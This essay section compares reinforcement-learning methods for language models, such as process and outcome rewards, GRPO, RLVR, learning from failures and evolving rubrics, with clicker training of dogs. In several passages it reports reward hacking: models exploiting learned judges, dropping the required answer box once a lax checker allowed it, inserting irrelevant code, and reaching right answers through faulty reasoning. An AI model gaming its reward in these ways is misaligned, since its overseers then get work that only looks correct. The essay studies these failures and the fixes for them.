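A single score creates a credit assignment problem. Suppose a language model solves a maths problem in ten steps and goes wrong at the seventh. A low score for the answer makes all ten steps less likely, including the six good ones. If two mistakes cancel out, the answer is right and a high score reinforces both. Researchers therefore distinguish *outcome* feedback, on the final result, from *process* feedback, on each step.

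*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two kinds of feedback on grade-school problems. One model learned only from whether its final answers were right, while another imitated worked solutions written by people. Each then made 96 attempts at every test problem, and the researchers selected an answer either by majority vote or with the help of a reward model.

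| | Trained on final answers | Trained on worked solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer, majority vote | 23.5% | 22.3% |
| Faulty reasoning behind a right answer, majority vote | 19.8% | 11.4% |
| Wrong answer, with reward model | 16.6% | 14.8% |
| Faulty reasoning behind a right answer, with reward model | 12.4% | 4.4% |

Outcome feedback did little harm to the answers, but more of them rested on bad reasoning. The reasoning figures are rough, because the people checking the steps often disagreed. The 12.4% figure would be 2.1% if an error counted only when both checkers saw it, and 22.8% if one checker's objection were enough. Still, the pattern resembles the case of the Labrador that got its ball late, where the reward for finding the odour also reinforced an unrelated habit of lifting its paw.

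A year later, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues collected process feedback on a much larger scale in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). People read solutions written by a language model and marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, up to the first mistake. They produced about 800,000 usable labels on 75,000 solutions. A reward model trained on these labels estimates the probability that each step is right and multiplies the probabilities to score the solution, so a solution with ten steps at 95% each scores about 60%.

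The researchers used this reward model to pick the best of many attempts at each problem. It picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 problems from MATH, a collection of difficult mathematics problems. On recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 attempts per question, it was right 72.9% of the time. On the same exams, a reward model trained on final answers was right 63.8% of the time, and taking the most common answer was right 61.3% of the time.

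Those two reward models had learned from different solutions. In a smaller experiment where only the labels differed, process feedback produced the better reward model at every dataset size. Lightman and colleagues attribute this to credit assignment. Most attempts at a hard problem contain a mistake somewhere, so knowing only that an attempt failed gives little information, whereas a step label shows where it failed. But they did not use the reward models to train the model that wrote the solutions, so their results don't show whether step labels would improve that model.

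Clicking for each part of a spin resembles this step-by-step feedback, but Lightman and colleagues cite no animal research, so this is only a resemblance. Their labelling also had a problem that a dog trainer would recognise. In the early sessions, people labelled several candidates for each step, and the solution continued from a randomly picked positive one, or from a neutral one if none was positive. Solutions often got stuck in a long series of steps that were reasonable but hardly advanced them. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) likewise warns that step feedback can produce needlessly long reasoning unless something also constrains the whole answer.

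### When software does the marking

Human step labels are expensive, so researchers looked for substitutes. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes how they moved from human annotators to sampled continuations, in which the model finishes a partial solution several times and the share of correct endings becomes the label. *LeanPRM* itself takes labels from Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

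According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek gave up on step scores because steps in general reasoning are hard to define and check, and because a model trained with a learned judge finds ways to score well without doing what the designers wanted, which engineers call *reward hacking*. DeepSeek instead trained its R1-Zero model with fixed rules that checked the final answer and the format, an approach called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

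According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the resulting model reasoned well, but its text was hard to read and mixed languages. The rules had covered neither problem. For the finished R1, DeepSeek added a reward for sticking to one language. It also brought back preference-based reward models for helpfulness and safety, but only in a late stage, once the reasoning was established, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024).

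An automatic check is more like Skinner's early apparatus than a clicker trainer. Like a feeder wired to a lever, it doesn't tire, and it rewards any response that meets its criterion, intended or not. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (Singh, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports an example. The models were supposed to put the final answer in a box, but the checker also accepted unboxed answers, and the models gradually stopped using the box. A stricter checker prevented this without reducing accuracy.

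Both DeepSeek and Singh and colleagues used an algorithm called GRPO (group-relative policy optimization). The model writes several answers to the same problem, and each gets credit according to how it compares with the group:

$$A_g = \frac{R_g - \bar{R}}{\operatorname{std}(R)}$$

$R_g$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, $\bar{R}$ is the group's average reward, and $\operatorname{std}(R)$ is the standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards vary. For a group of eight answers, the credits are roughly as follows.

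| Right answers out of 8 | Credit for each right answer | Credit for each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none to score |

Under GRPO, a right answer gets less positive feedback as the model masters a problem, and a wrong answer gets a larger penalty. The COACH paper describes human trainers' feedback in nearly the same way. Both methods build on the advantage function of reinforcement learning, so the similarity is not evidence that anyone modeled GRPO on human trainers.

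### What step scores cost

Plain GRPO gives every token of an answer the same credit. Singh and colleagues tested whether finer credit is worth the extra computation. They cut each solution at five places, had the model continue from each cut four times, and used the share of continuations that ended correctly as the value of that point. Each segment earned the change in value from its start to its end, so a segment over which the chance of success fell from 75% to 25% got −0.5. This credit has the form of a potential-based bonus, with the chance of success as the potential.

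After the same number of updates, a small model trained with these step scores was 1.5 percentage points more accurate than one trained with plain GRPO. But the continuations made up 91% of all the text the model generated. Given the same amount of text, plain GRPO made 584 updates instead of 50 and finished 14.3 points ahead. Given the same training time, it was 7.8 points ahead. Using fewer continuations narrowed the gap, but none of the four kinds of step score tested beat plain GRPO. A dog trainer doesn't face this trade-off, because she can see at a glance that a quarter turn is on the way to a spin, and clicking takes almost no effort.

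Scoring only the outcome also has theoretical support. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove that, under standard assumptions about how well the data cover the possibilities, learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from steps, up to a factor that grows polynomially with the number of steps. They suspect that any gap in practice comes from the algorithms. A polynomial factor can still be large when a task takes hundreds of steps, so the theorem doesn't settle which kind of feedback is better for long tasks. They also prove that the advantage function of any policy, the quantity used in COACH, can serve as an optimal step-level reward.

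Step-level credit has done better on long tasks. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) describes training language models to act over many steps, as in answering questions by searching. Under GRPO, the reward sometimes collapsed abruptly because the algorithm couldn't separate the good actions in an attempt from the bad ones. A method that assigned credit to single actions could learn from the correct actions in failed attempts, and it improved quickly and steadily. This doesn't conflict with Singh and colleagues' result, because their models were small and their solutions were only a few hundred tokens long.

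Much of the work in 2026 assumes that step feedback is useful and tries to make it trustworthy. *VeriGate* (2026) keeps the automatic answer check, which is reliable but doesn't assess the steps, and looks for a safe way to add a learned step judge, which is informative but can be exploited. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) replaces the learned judge with small programs that check each step against a stated requirement.

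### Learning from failures alone

Clicker trainers build behaviour from successes. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) tested this approach and its reverse on language models. They had Qwen2.5-Math-7B write eight answers to each of 7,500 mathematics problems. One version of the model learned only from the right answers and another only from the wrong ones. The second method, which they call "negative reinforcement", lowers the probability of wrong answers, so in psychology it would be punishment.

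They measured *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is right. Pass@1 measures how reliable a model is, and pass@256 measures how wide a range of problems it can solve. These are the results on the MATH test problems.

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 63.2 | 91.6 | 96.9 |
| Right answers only | 74.1 | 86.2 | 91.2 |
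| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 92.4 | 96.9 |
| Both, with GRPO | 76.3 | 90.6 | 95.5 |
| Both, with right answers at one-tenth weight | 76.6 | 92.4 | 96.7 |

A model trained only on its mistakes did nearly as well on the first attempt as one trained with GRPO, and it could still solve the full range of problems it could solve before. Training only on successes made the model more reliable, but it could no longer solve some problems even in 256 attempts.

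An example with a single token shows why. Suppose a model choosing a number gives "6" a probability of 50%, "7" 30% and "2" 20%. If it writes "6" and the answer is wrong, the update lowers the score for "6" by 0.25 units and raises "7" by 0.15 and "2" by 0.10, in proportion to their probabilities. If it writes "7" and the answer is right, the update raises "7" by 0.21 and lowers "6" by 0.15 and "2" by 0.06, even if "2" would also have led to a right answer. Repeated success therefore makes the alternatives less likely, while punishment shifts probability mainly to the alternatives that were already likely, and stops once the model no longer makes the mistake.

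This depends on two conditions that don't hold for a dog. The model has to write something, so probability taken from one token must go to others, whereas a punished dog can lie down and do nothing. The model has also already read an enormous amount of text, so its second choice is often good. Zhu and colleagues tested only Qwen models, which are known for strong reasoning, and a weaker model might have no good second choice. Training on mistakes alone also made performance decline after several hundred updates, but including right answers at a tenth of the usual weight prevented this. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) finds that successes sharpen correct reasoning, failures encourage exploration, and training needs both.

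None of this comes from animal trainers, and it goes against their usual advice. The closest parallel is Hou the dolphin, who became inventive after trainers stopped rewarding repetition. The evidence against harsh dog training is mostly about the dogs' stress, so it gives little guidance on which numerical feedback helps a language model learn.

Failures can also be more reliable evidence than passes, because a program that crashes is certainly wrong, while one that passes a few tests may still be wrong. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, therefore treat answers that pass such checks as unlabelled and train only on those that fail. They report that, when no complete check is available, this gives better pass@k on code, logic and mathematics than other methods.

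*Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites evidence that near misses are much more instructive than random wrong answers, and describes training a separate model to write plausible wrong solutions. Lightman and colleagues had similarly found that showing their reward model mostly convincing wrong answers made each label about 2.6 times as useful.

### Raising the standard

When the answers in a GRPO group are all correct or all incorrect, none of them earns credit, so a model learns nothing from problems it always solves or never solves. Singh and colleagues used a small predictor to choose problems that the model would solve about half the time. A dog trainer makes a similar judgement when she asks for slightly more than the dog reliably does. Choosing problems this way raised accuracy by 1.7 points in one model and 0.8 in another, for the same amount of generated text. These gains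 were modest, and plain GRPO came within half a point of the predictor method after the researchers doubled plain GRPO's initial learning rate.

An essay or a research report has no correct answer to check against, so a second language model often grades the text using a *rubric*, a list of criteria with points for each. *EvoRubrics* (2026) points out that a fixed rubric is so strict early in training that every answer scores badly, while later so many answers meet every criterion that the scores no longer separate good from better. An animal trainer would have the same two problems if they demanded a full circle on the first day or still clicked for a quarter turn in the last week.

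Several systems now rewrite the rubric as the model improves. *RARE* (2026) describes replacing any criterion that the model's answers already satisfy with a check on a remaining difference between them. The number of criteria and the maximum score stay the same, so a given score becomes harder to earn. In *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (2026), the reward for good reasoning rose during training under a fixed rubric but fell under a changing one, because the changing rubric was getting harder. The model trained with the changing rubric still gradually overtook the one trained with the fixed rubric. Its falling reward did not mean that training was failing, just as Cobot's average reward fell while it learned its users' tastes.

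A new rubric can also prohibit a behavior. The research assistant in *DR Tulu* (2025) unexpectedly began putting irrelevant code into its answers. By comparing several answers, the system detected the code and added a criterion against it. The code then became less frequent.

Changing a rubric can make grading easier as well as demand more of the model. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) follows one rubric for a problem about the area of a rectangle. At first it mostly checked the result. After 350 training steps it listed the equations a solution should contain, such as $A = 24x - x^2$. By step 700 it had reorganised these into stages from setup to presentation, and the criteria had become easier to verify.

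The vocabulary in this work suggests that it draws on curriculum learning. *EvoRubrics*, for example, describes an "auto-curriculum". The similarity to the rising criterion in the spin lesson was therefore probably not inherited from animal training, or was inherited only distantly.

The standard can also rise without anyone changing it. Zhu and colleagues point out that in RLHF, engineers often subtract a batch's average score from each answer's score. An answer that scores 5 gets +2 in a batch that averages 3, but −2 once the model has improved and the average is 7. Like the virtual dog's detour, the same answer is first rewarded and later punished, even though its score from the reward model is still 5.

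### Where the comparison with a dog misleads

The people who compare a language model's answers rarely see it learn. Those who judged the Reddit summaries received batches that mixed summaries from the current model, an earlier version and the original data. These raters can't gradually reduce their praise, go back a step when the model stops improving, or notice that it has picked up a bad habit. The engineers, or their software, have to do these things using the scores.

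Delayed feedback, which greatly slowed learning in Grice's rats, matters far less for language models. A computer stores every token of an answer and can apply a score to exactly those tokens hours later. Training therefore requires neither a click to bridge the delay nor the estimate of a trainer's reaction time that TAMER used. It still requires credit assignment, because the stored answer doesn't show which step made it wrong.

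Dogs also learn from far fewer attempts than language models. Agnes the Dalmatian was running up a wall within twenty minutes, while Zhu and colleagues' model wrote 60,000 answers for each pass through its problems. *Hippocampus-Inspired Cognitive Architecture (HICA) for Operant Conditioning* (2022) argues that present-day reinforcement learning resembles evolution more than operant conditioning, because it takes many trials and produces brittle behaviour.

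Sam Ringer's more basic objection, in *Models don't get reward*, is that the model never receives the reward. In training, the model produces an answer, separate software computes a score, and an update makes such answers more or less likely. The usual explanation of reinforcement learning, that a program gets a reward as a dog gets a biscuit, suggests a learner that wants the reward. Ringer instead compares training to asking a hundred dogs to sit and breeding only from those that do, which eventually produces dogs that sit although none ever got a biscuit.

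His example is CoinRun, a game in which a program learned to run right because the coin was always at the right-hand end. When researchers moved the coin, the program still ran right. Reward had made running right more frequent without training the program to pursue coins or reward. One reader replied that the breeding analogy is also misleading, because training adjusts a single model gradually and so favours solutions whose slightly worse versions also score well.

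*Reward is not the optimization target* makes a related argument, but only about methods that adjust behaviour directly after each score, as the methods used to train language models usually do. *When is reward ever the optimization target* records the writer Gwern's objection that a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms do aim at reward. Knox and Stone's maze robots, which planned their routes by the approval they expected, are a clear example. The biscuit picture fits those robots better than it fits a language model trained with GRPO. Skinner's definition covers both, because it depends only on whether the behaviour becomes more frequent.

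In RLHF, human judgement still sets the goal, as it does in clicker training, but people compare finished attempts instead of signalling during the behaviour. RLVR replaces the human judge with an automatic check, much as earlier animal experiments used an apparatus to deliver rewards. Neither method kept the click that marks the right moment or the trainers' preference for reward over punishment. Engineers seem to have arrived at crediting individual steps and gradually raising the standard largely on their own.
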